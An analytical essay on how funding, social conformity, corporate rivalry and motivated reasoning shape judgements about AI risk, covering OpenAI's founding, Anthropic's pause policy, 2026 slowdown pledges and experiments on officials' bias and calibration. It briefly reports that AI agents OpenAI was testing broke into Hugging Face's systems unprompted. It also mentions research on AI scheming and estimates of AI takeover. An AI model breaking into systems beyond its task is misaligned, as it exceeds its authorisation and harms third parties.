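The best measurements of how industry funding affects research come from medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable conclusion. They did no worse on most of the usual quality measures, such as how they randomised patients, so sloppy methods don't explain the difference.

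A sponsor can get favourable results by choosing what to test, without biasing anyone's judgement. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90 per cent of the trials funded by a manufacturer, the overall result favoured that manufacturer's drug, so trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions. One possible cause was that sponsors compared their own drug with an unsuitable dose of the rival's.

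A sponsor can also choose which results to publish. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what later appeared in journals.

| The regulator's verdict | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or doubtful (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

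About half of the trials had succeeded, but a doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 per cent had. Because 22 trials were missing from the journals, she would have overestimated the success rate even if every author had analysed the data perfectly.

Hiring can produce the same pattern. Henry Stelfox and colleagues (1998) studied authors who had written about the safety of a class of heart drugs. They found that 96 per cent of those who supported the drugs had financial ties to a manufacturer, compared with 37 per cent of the critics. Money may have changed the supporters' minds, but the manufacturers may equally have offered consulting work to doctors who already liked the drugs.

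Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) isolated the effect of the employer on experts' judgement by assigning the employer at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution expert above about 80 per cent of the defence experts. The gap was larger on the scale that left more to the expert's discretion. Because these were trained professionals on a short contract, the result is probably the best evidence that paying someone to assess a risk can change the assessment.

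Experts may not notice their own bias. A consultant who once worked for a medical device maker wrote in a blog comment that nobody had ever pressed him for a good result. About ten years later he reread his study of the device's cost-effectiveness and found that he had shaded almost every estimate slightly in its favour. Each estimate looked reasonable, and the journal's reviewers had noticed nothing. If ten such choices each inflate a product's value by 5 per cent, and the errors multiply, the final figure is 63 per cent too high.

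### Money in AI research

The available figures on AI research mostly show who funds it and who sets its agenda. Nur Ahmed and colleagues (2023) found that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) studied computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that, of those whose funding they could identify, more than half had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's support for medical research, but didn't test whether the funded researchers reached different conclusions. AI safety seems to have no equivalent of Lundh's review of industry-funded medical studies.

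A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from people who left. But if they are right, published research would understate AI's dangers even if no researcher were biased, just as selective publication made journals overstate the benefit of antidepressants.

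However, the blogger thezvi, who is often critical of AI companies, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that official risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google have often been embarrassing for the companies and very alarming. Outsiders still can't tell how much the companies leave out. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the company.

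Donors can have a similar influence in the opposite direction. Many non-profits that study AI safety depend on funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar and counts AI among the largest threats to humanity. Transformer reports that one such funder, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to work on transformative AI since January 2024. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.) Someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to apply for this money, so grant recipients will be worried about AI on average, even if none of them changed their views to get a grant.

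Concentrated money can also lead a whole field to choose the same approach. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Alternatively, many people may have independently found it promising. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its work on it, so the approach's popularity did not stop at least one large laboratory from changing course.

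### Fitting in

Critch blamed academics' long silence about AI risk on fear of looking weird. Transformer quoted two academics who remember a similar atmosphere. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal, says most of his colleagues saw people who worried about extinction as very fringe. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the suspicion such people met to what people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Their colleagues may have feared for their reputations, but they may also have read the arguments and found them bad. Saphra's comparison fits the second explanation better, because someone who fears only for their reputation need not be suspicious of the idea.

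Conformity also affects AI safety researchers, because their community is small and insular. They often publish on web forums instead of in journals, and many of their friends, partners and former colleagues work at the companies they assess. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warned that research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers was repeating the mistakes of the 1970s, when some scientists read too much into apes' use of sign language. They noted that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the papers, and that people worried about rogue AI may be inclined to see it. However, publishing outside journals lets the group share results quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed.

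Friendship may also have kept safety researchers quiet. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists reasons people in the field gave for not campaigning against fast progress. One was that it would mean turning on friends who build AI, whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously inside the companies. Another was that criticism would discourage the most careful companies and leave the reckless ones in front. Staying quiet for either reason could be sound strategy. *What just happened?* describes a "lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently" and attributes it to an unwillingness to challenge the powerful. A researcher who hopes to be hired by one of these companies may favor quiet diplomacy because of the arguments for it or because of that hope, and she probably couldn't say for certain which had persuaded her.

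Some members of effective altruism have complained about its incentives more generally. They point out that the people who argue for its projects mostly work on them, that high-status outsiders rarely challenge them, and that organisations evaluating their own work almost never conclude that it wasn't worth the money. These evaluations can't show whether the organisations are biased, because good organisations would report good results too. It would be stronger evidence of bias if outsiders who redid the evaluations consistently got lower figures. This has happened in a few cases, but nobody has checked a representative sample.

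The pressure to stay silent has since weakened. In a preference cascade, people start to voice an opinion they had been hiding once enough others do. Unlike in an information cascade, their statements give listeners new information, because the speakers already held the opinion on other grounds. thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, applies the idea to the growing number of AI researchers who spoke publicly about the danger in autumn 2026. However, outsiders cannot distinguish a researcher who is finally saying what she thought in 2018 from one who became worried last week because her colleagues were.

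### What a crowd loses by comparing notes

Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing (2011) tested how seeing one another's answers affects a group's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw the others' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw neither.

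When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole didn't become more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up near the edge of the narrowed range of answers, or outside it.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and four people guess 40, 80, 120 and 200, an average of 110. After seeing one another's guesses, they revise them to 105, 108, 112 and 115, which still average 110. An adviser who judged the group's uncertainty by the spread of its guesses would have considered 100 possible at first, but would now rule it out.

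In the same example, the students' typical error fell from 50 to 10, so each student benefits from listening to the others. The psychologist Simon Farrell made this point in a reply to the study. But whoever has to combine the opinions is worse off, because four opinions are weaker evidence when the people holding them have conferred.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that groups' estimates became more accurate when everyone had the same number of contacts. When one person was connected to everybody, the group drifted towards that person's estimate, whether it was good or bad. A field with a few prominent forecasters and one dominant funder looks more like the second kind of group.

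### The founding of OpenAI

The emails of OpenAI's founders show fear and rank at an AI company unusually directly. Some came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI published others in its defence. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, the laboratory Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

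By 2017 OpenAI's founders also distrusted one another. While they were negotiating over a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that the proposed terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. He asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since Altman's stated reasons had changed.

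These emails strongly suggest that fear of a rival affected a decision, but they don't show that the fear was excessive. Google had the leading laboratory and far more computing power than anyone else, so a reasonable person could have wanted a counterweight. Altman was also trying to win over a donor he knew was afraid of Google. Whoever runs such a company decides whether to halt a dangerous project, so a founder could want the job out of concern for safety rather than vanity. The two sides in the lawsuit also chose many of the emails to help their own cases.

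Alexander, drawing on a New Yorker article, recounts that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, hired Page Hedley as a policy adviser in 2017. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would avoid an arms race and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise money and win, though we have only Hedley's account of the conversation. Brockman may have been motivated by rivalry, or he may have reasonably judged that a company without money would have no influence over any coalition.

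Amodei left and cofounded Anthropic after disagreements over safety. Sutskever and Musk later started their own AI companies. El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA*, an opinion article, observes that people who feared AI kept responding by building more of it. Each departure may have been sensible for someone who distrusted the company he was leaving, but the departures added competitors to the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors can make a disaster more likely even if nobody misjudges anything.

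### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It removed that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This looks like motivated reasoning, because Anthropic gave up the promise as it was becoming expensive to keep. But the new rule may still be sound. In the earlier racing game, an unbiased developer whose rival is racing should race too, unless a second racer adds too much danger.

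Anthropic had also made part of this argument before it needed it, which makes the argument less suspicious than if it had been invented afterwards. An October 2024 version of its policy said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer was creating a similar danger without such safeguards, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. But the 2024 text was a narrow exception in a footnote, and by 2026 similar reasoning had replaced the rule.

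Anthropic's new condition leaves plenty of room for bias, because the company itself judges how large its lead is. The condition may also not apply often. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If they all adopted the condition and none was clearly ahead, none would have to pause.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The same month, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which said that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body that could test models and eventually coordinate a slowdown.

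Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September before his stock options vested. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models more slowly. He asked for outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with China. He said pacing did not mean halting training. Business Standard reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, and that Altman promised to let in evaluators too.

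At first the companies' schedules barely changed. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none of them had named a model it would delay as part of the initiative. El Espectador reports that two days after endorsing the essay, Musk announced a series of new Grok models and Altman announced several launches. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. According to Freedom Bunker, it then released its most powerful models yet on 9 November and went public on 19 November. Google had released four new frontier models by then. thezvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI also released two new models that month.

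The companies also showed some restraint. Before the essay appeared, OpenAI had slowed its scaling in August and delayed parts of its work on its Astra model while it strengthened safeguards, and Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October after internal safety tests. A list of launches leaves out the models that companies held back, so it makes them look less careful than they were.

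ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that on 30 November Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next model, with the first and largest stage of its training to begin in January instead of November. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* adds that no particular breach had caused the delay and that the company might extend it. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It barred each new frontier model from helping to build its successors for 14 days, and Amodei wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days.

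If the leading companies are about three months apart, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a typical lead, but it is small compared with the speed of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a company that lost six weeks in a year would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier rate.

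Critics suspected that Anthropic had simply missed a deadline. Its prospectus had disclosed a postponement of more than a month in late October, and gave protection against theft of the model as the reason. This disclosure counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, since a company can be sued for misleading investors. But preventing theft also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company might have accepted the delay even without concern for the public.

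The companies have also only partly kept their promise about evaluators. thezvi reports that they have let evaluators in but not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators were supposed to check whether everyone was really slowing down, so their limited access weakens the part of the plan that could have made a competitor's promises believable.

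### Whether the warnings are a commercial plot

Some commentators concluded that the warnings were advertising, or a way to get rules that only large companies could afford. US vice-president JD Vance said it felt a little weird to have AI companies begging for regulation, and called it "a bit of a Trojan horse". Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, told PYMNTS (*Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*) that most business customers don't use the newest models. A commercial motive is therefore plausible, since the laboratories could save billions on training and sell what they already have while new rules held back cheaper Chinese and open models.

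Alexander thinks the stories about a plot are clearly false. Besides the worried academics in the AI Impacts survey, he points to insiders who gave up a great deal to raise the alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 without signing an agreement not to criticise it. Amodei was debating how AI might destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. Alexander adds that Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried, unlike Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for the same work, so a stake in the industry doesn't always lead people to give warnings.

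Other evidence also counts against the idea that the warnings are marketing. thezvi points out that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about the danger, which they would be unlikely to do if frightening people were good for business. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, signed the July statement. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) said he believed that everyone he knew who had signed it was sincere. He later resigned because his team was designing chips to make AI faster. He also suspected that people alleged ulterior motives partly because they were afraid the warnings might be true, but this suspicion is no easier to check than his critics' claims about him.

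The critics' best reply is that their argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy, because people can be sincere and wrong. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* says few have considered this possibility. A resignation that costs someone millions is strong evidence of what she believes, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true. Amodei's record from 2013 also doesn't explain the remedy he prefers now. Someone may have worried about AI for his whole career and still conclude, once he runs an AI company, that the safest plan is for it to keep building AI.

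Selection could produce this result even if nobody changed their mind. Of the people who worried about AI in 2013, those who decided that nobody should build it didn't go on to run AI companies, but some who thought a careful company could make things safer did. We should therefore expect the heads of such companies to hold that view sincerely, whether or not it is correct.

### Why the companies' words and conduct differ

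The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks self-deception explains much of the gap between what AI companies say and what they do. He writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that sincere worry is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". On his account, evolution gave people both selfish and cooperative motives, and life among strangers made these harder to reconcile. To avoid the pain of letting themselves or others down, people tell themselves stories in which they manage the conflict better than they do, and they give reasons for their actions that support this self-image.

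Goertzel, who has also spent years trying to build artificial general intelligence, says the same is true of him. His account can explain why an executive warns about a race while preparing his next launch, but it would fit almost any other conduct equally well. If Amodei had stopped all training, Goertzel could have attributed that to Amodei's wish to see himself as a saviour. Supporting the self-deception reading would require evidence that the companies judge the same risk differently when caution is expensive.

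Competitive pressure can keep companies racing even if nobody is mistaken. El Espectador's writer argues that nobody need be lying either, since each company could prefer a slower race and still lose ground by slowing alone. This explains the timing fairly well. The companies quickly promised evaluators, which barely reduced their lead, but at first announced no delays to models, which could have reduced it a lot. It explains Anthropic's later delay less well, unless the delay was mainly about theft. Competition also can't fully explain why a company that helped start the race stays in it when it could leave. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that if Amodei really thinks AI could end humanity, he has no business running Anthropic.

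Amodei's (2026) answer, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is that leading makes everyone safer. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that good practices are affordable and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are large, and because he thinks AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

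Alexander has made a related case against careful companies stopping alone. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so if the race goes on, it is worth having people who take the danger seriously inside the leading companies. thezvi disagrees, and thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if companies build AI as fast as they can, and thinks they should probably slow down now. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself.

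But Amodei himself says the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. This weakens the case for leading, because a company in second place could set most of the same examples while pushing the field forward less. Neither Amodei nor his critics have measured how much less. Without a measurement, someone who wants to lead can easily persuade himself that he should.

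Of the three readings, competition explains the most with the fewest assumptions, and selection explains why the people in charge sincerely believe that taking part is right. Self-deception may also play a part, but the public record can be explained without it. Amodei could make his reasons easier to tell apart by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it, which, according to thezvi, Alexander has asked him. A developer kept from pausing only by competition would say yes, so one who said no would need a reason to continue other than China or OpenAI. Anthropic could also make the commitment to stop if AI can't be built safely more informative by saying beforehand which results would change its mind.

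## Experiments on politicians and national security officials

Governments may decide whether AI companies slow down, so it matters how well legislators and national security officials judge evidence. They have more practice at this than the students in most psychology experiments. But politicians tend to hold stronger opinions than other people, which could make them more biased. Researchers have tested both groups, though mostly on topics unrelated to AI.

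### Reading a table with an unwelcome answer

In November 2014 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues emailed all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part in their experiments. The councillors first said whether they thought public bodies or private companies were better at providing public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Later, some of them saw a table of how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two invented schools, and were asked which school had done better. The question had only one right answer, because 84 per cent of parents were satisfied with one school and 75 per cent with the other. But the table gave numbers of parents instead of percentages, so finding the answer took some arithmetic.

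Some councillors saw the schools labelled only A and B, while others saw one labelled public and the other private. The remaining councillors did the same task with road maintenance instead of schools.

| What the councillors saw | Share who picked the better provider |
|---|---|
| Providers called A and B | 73–77% |
| Public and private providers, with an answer that suited the councillor's views | 84–98% |
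| Public and private providers, with an answer most at odds with the councillor's views | 38–61% |

The worst of these groups did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Half of the councillors with strong views may have ignored the table and named the side they preferred, while the other half read it as well as the councillors who saw A and B. About 38 per cent would then be right when the answer was unwelcome, which is close to the lowest figure, and 88 per cent when it was welcome. Alternatively, they may all have read the table but stopped as soon as they found a reading they liked.

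The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, all except the one in which a public provider was better at maintaining roads. Differing priors are a less likely explanation here than in many experiments, because Baekgaard and colleagues had asked the councillors to go only by the figures in front of them. Without that instruction, a councillor who knows a lot of good public schools might reasonably doubt that one survey of parents shows which school is better. Even with it, the councillors may have used the words "public" and "private" as a shortcut, without particularly wanting either answer.

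All the councillors then did a third task, on rehabilitation after injuries. They saw results for one, three or five kinds of injury, and the same provider was better for every kind, with a success rate of about 83 per cent against 75. Baekgaard and colleagues expected opinions to matter less as the evidence grew, but when the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who liked the answer and those who disliked it widened from 28 percentage points with one kind of injury to 50 with five. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the answer. The share of them who answered correctly rose from 77 to 92 per cent, while the share among the others hardly changed.

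A prior can't easily explain this result, because it should count for less as evidence accumulates. Overload might explain it, since five sets of figures are harder to read than one. But this result is much less certain than the first result, because only one of the four relevant comparisons was statistically significant.

Two years later, 1,006 ordinary Danes did the same tasks. Their opinions affected their answers about schools but not roads, and overall the bias was about as large as the politicians'. Experience with policy information therefore didn't seem to protect the councillors, and their stronger opinions didn't make them clearly more biased. Christensen and Moynihan also found that making politicians explain their answers increased the bias.

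Civil servants did better on a similar test. Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, repeated the experiment with 438 policy officials in the Flemish government in Belgium. About 11 per cent chose the wrong provider when the providers were labelled A and B. When they were labelled public and private, 10.8 per cent chose wrongly if the private provider was better and 5.5 per cent if the public one was, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling officials that politicians were strongly interested in their advice had no detectable effect either.

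Migchelbrink and colleagues suggest that the officials may still have had some bias against private providers. However, they base this on an estimate for someone who scored 0 for support of public provision, and nobody in the sample could have scored 0 because the scale ran from 1 to 7.

These officials were nearly all university graduates whose work involves reading such figures, so they were less likely to misread a table. The sample was probably large enough to reveal a bias as big as the Danish councillors', but not a small one. Similarly, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016) found no significant sign that judges' and lawyers' political views affected their professional judgements. Training may therefore protect people from bias within their own speciality, but an official who reads budget figures every day may have had no practice with safety tests of AI models.

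### Politicians, officials and the public

Politicians also make mistakes that have little to do with ideology. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks, such as voting on whether to extend a small loan programme, to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to people outside politics. The politicians were more inclined than the others to keep backing a project because of money already spent on it. They also stuck more closely to whatever the researchers presented as existing policy, and the wording of a choice strongly affected which risks they would take. A government that had spent heavily on an AI race might therefore carry on after the case for it had weakened, and one that had invested in an AI treaty might likewise keep to it for too long.

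Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared leaders and the public more broadly by collecting experiments run on both groups. Each experiment measured how much a change, such as a new detail in an imaginary crisis, altered people's answers. Leaders and the public reacted significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons, according to *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022). This is a good reason to expect that many findings about ordinary people also apply to officials. It doesn't show that the two groups react the same way, because a comparison with only a few leaders can miss a real difference.

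Kertzer also found that leaders and the public held similar views on foreign policy after he adjusted for their demographic characteristics. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) takes his work to mean that elites argue from the biases of their class and not from expertise. That goes too far, since leaders differ from the public partly in education, which may give them knowledge as well as biases.

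Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, compared the factual beliefs of American government officials with those of the public. The officials were consistently better informed but just as divided by party. This can happen if officials in both parties are better informed than their party's voters by the same amount. For example, if 40 per cent of one party's voters and 60 per cent of the other's know some fact, and the figures for officials are 60 and 80 per cent, the gap between the parties is 20 points in both groups.

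### When officials accept unwelcome evidence

Other experiments had more hopeful results than the Danish ones. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021) surveyed American state and local policymakers, drawn at random from a list covering about 98 per cent of the relevant governments. Lee showed them expert findings on three policy questions, chosen so that some findings would be awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. He compared policymakers who had seen a finding with others who had not, and compared the same people's opinions before and after seeing one. The beliefs and policy preferences of those who saw a finding moved towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their party.

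Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code and got almost exactly his results. This makes an error in the calculations unlikely, but it doesn't show that a new group of policymakers would react the same way. A later experiment with local officials, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, also found that strong evidence can change their attitudes.

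*How research affects policy*, by Jonas Hjort and his coauthors, describes two experiments in Brazil. In the first, mayors and other municipal officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they got them. They also gave more weight to larger studies. In the second, the researchers told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

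The Danish and American results may differ because the tasks differed. The Danish councillors had to work out the answer from raw numbers, which gave them a chance to make mistakes, and they tended to make ones that suited them. Lee's policymakers only had to accept or reject a conclusion that experts had already reached. Someone who would misread a table about private schools might still believe a plain statement from a source she trusts.

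Lee's result counts against the idea that policymakers flatly reject unwelcome findings, but Lee's policymakers may still have given such findings too little weight. The earlier reader who counted results of 3 to 1 as only 1.5 to 1 had this bias and still moved towards the evidence.

Policymakers may also give the answer they think a researcher wants, especially just after reading what the experts think. This explains the Brazilian result less convincingly, because the municipalities actually adopted the policy. But reminder letters are cheap and few mayors will have a political stake in opposing them, whereas a limit on the training of AI models would cost much more and have more determined opponents.

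### How sure national security officials are

People can also be too sure of their judgements without favouring either answer. A person is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the things she calls 70 per cent likely turn out to be true. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) tested the calibration of 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending courses at four military colleges, which mid-career officers often have to do before promotion. About a quarter of the officials were civilians.

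Each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of about 63,000 judgements. Most statements were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were predictions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

| Officials' estimate that a statement was true | How often it was true |
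|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident, and the problem was at least as bad for predictions as for facts. Using words instead of numbers didn't help much, since 32 per cent of the statements officials called "almost certain" were false.

Some of this overconfidence could reflect a choice of tricky questions. Volunteer forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, were much better calibrated, but they answered different questions. A fairer comparison is with 775 people recruited online, who took the same survey as one group of officials and were about as overconfident. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that Friedman has seen similar results among students and financial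 professionals.

Friedman scored the officials' accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between an estimate and the truth. The truth counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose an official gives each of ten statements a 90 per cent chance, and six are true. Her score is

(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

If she had said 60 per cent each time, it would have been

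(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

Anyone who always says 50 per cent, which amounts to saying "I don't know", scores 0.25. She would have done better with that answer than by saying 90 per cent, even though most of the statements were true.

Many of the real officials were in this position. The officials' average score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them scored worse than 0.250. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something about the subjects. But overconfidence worsened their scores more than this knowledge improved them.

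Friedman also tested a form of training that took about two minutes on average. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group of officials read a message saying that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less sure. These officials scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who hadn't read the message, and about nine-tenths of the gain came from greater caution.

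This is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still scored worse on average than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time. They also took the survey immediately after the training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The same advice could worsen the forecasts of people who are already too cautious. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit and found that the analysts were underconfident.

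Those forecasts were part of the analysts' work, whereas Friedman's officials answered quickly and alone. He accepts that his surveys measure intuition, but argues that first impressions influence later analysis and that senior officials often rely on them. He cites the George W. Bush administration, which made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

### A lean towards yes

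The officials were also too ready to believe that whatever statement they were considering was true. Friedman tested this by asking some officials how likely it was that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 per cent, but across 280 pairs of questions like this, they added up to 110 per cent on average.

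Friedman thinks this tendency may contribute to exaggerated views of foreign threats. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Other evidence suggested, correctly, that the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman suggests that asking how likely Iraq was to be building nuclear weapons may have made the mistake worse, and that analysts should consider several explanations together.

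But the tendency to say yes makes officials more afraid only when the question is about a threat. An official asked whether China is racing to build superintelligence may be too inclined to agree. If she is asked whether China would keep to an AI agreement, the same tendency would make her too trusting.

Overconfidence can likewise help or hinder cooperation. In the earlier racing game, where a disaster would lower each developer's payoff by 2, pacing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will pace is above 67 per cent. Suppose an official puts that chance at 90 per cent and is as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey. The true figure would be about 57 per cent, so better calibration would lead her to race. If a disaster would instead lower each developer's payoff by 6, a 29 per cent chance is enough to justify pacing. An official who says 10 per cent when the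 true figure is 32 would then race, whereas better calibration would lead her to pace.

### From schools and general knowledge to AI

To test how American state legislators respond to messages about AI, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on links or signed up for and attended an online seminar. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent. They consider the two equally effective because the difference is so small.

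The emails also presented AI as either a matter of technological competition or an ethical problem. Neither version attracted more interest, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true regardless of party. If fear of falling behind dominated legislators' thinking about AI, the emails about competition should have done better. But state legislators don't conduct foreign policy, and a click shows only that someone in the office was interested, not how well they judged the evidence.

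A better test would give officials evidence about AI and measure how much they changed their minds. In *How Do Policymakers Update*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville took this approach with evidence about policy programmes. They asked participants how likely various effects were, showed them results with randomly varied effect sizes and margins of error, and then asked again. Someone who reacts more to good news than to bad will gradually overrate a programme. The same method could show whether officials discount a failed AI safety test more than a passed one.

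No one has yet done this, and politicians could be either less or more biased about AI than the councillors were about Danish schools. They could be less biased because many have only recently begun to think about AI, while the councillors had long-standing opinions about private provision. That difference may be shrinking in the United States. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes early AI policymaking there as apparently bipartisan and examines how partisan divisions arose. Politicians could be more biased because the evidence on AI is much more ambiguous than a table with one right answer.

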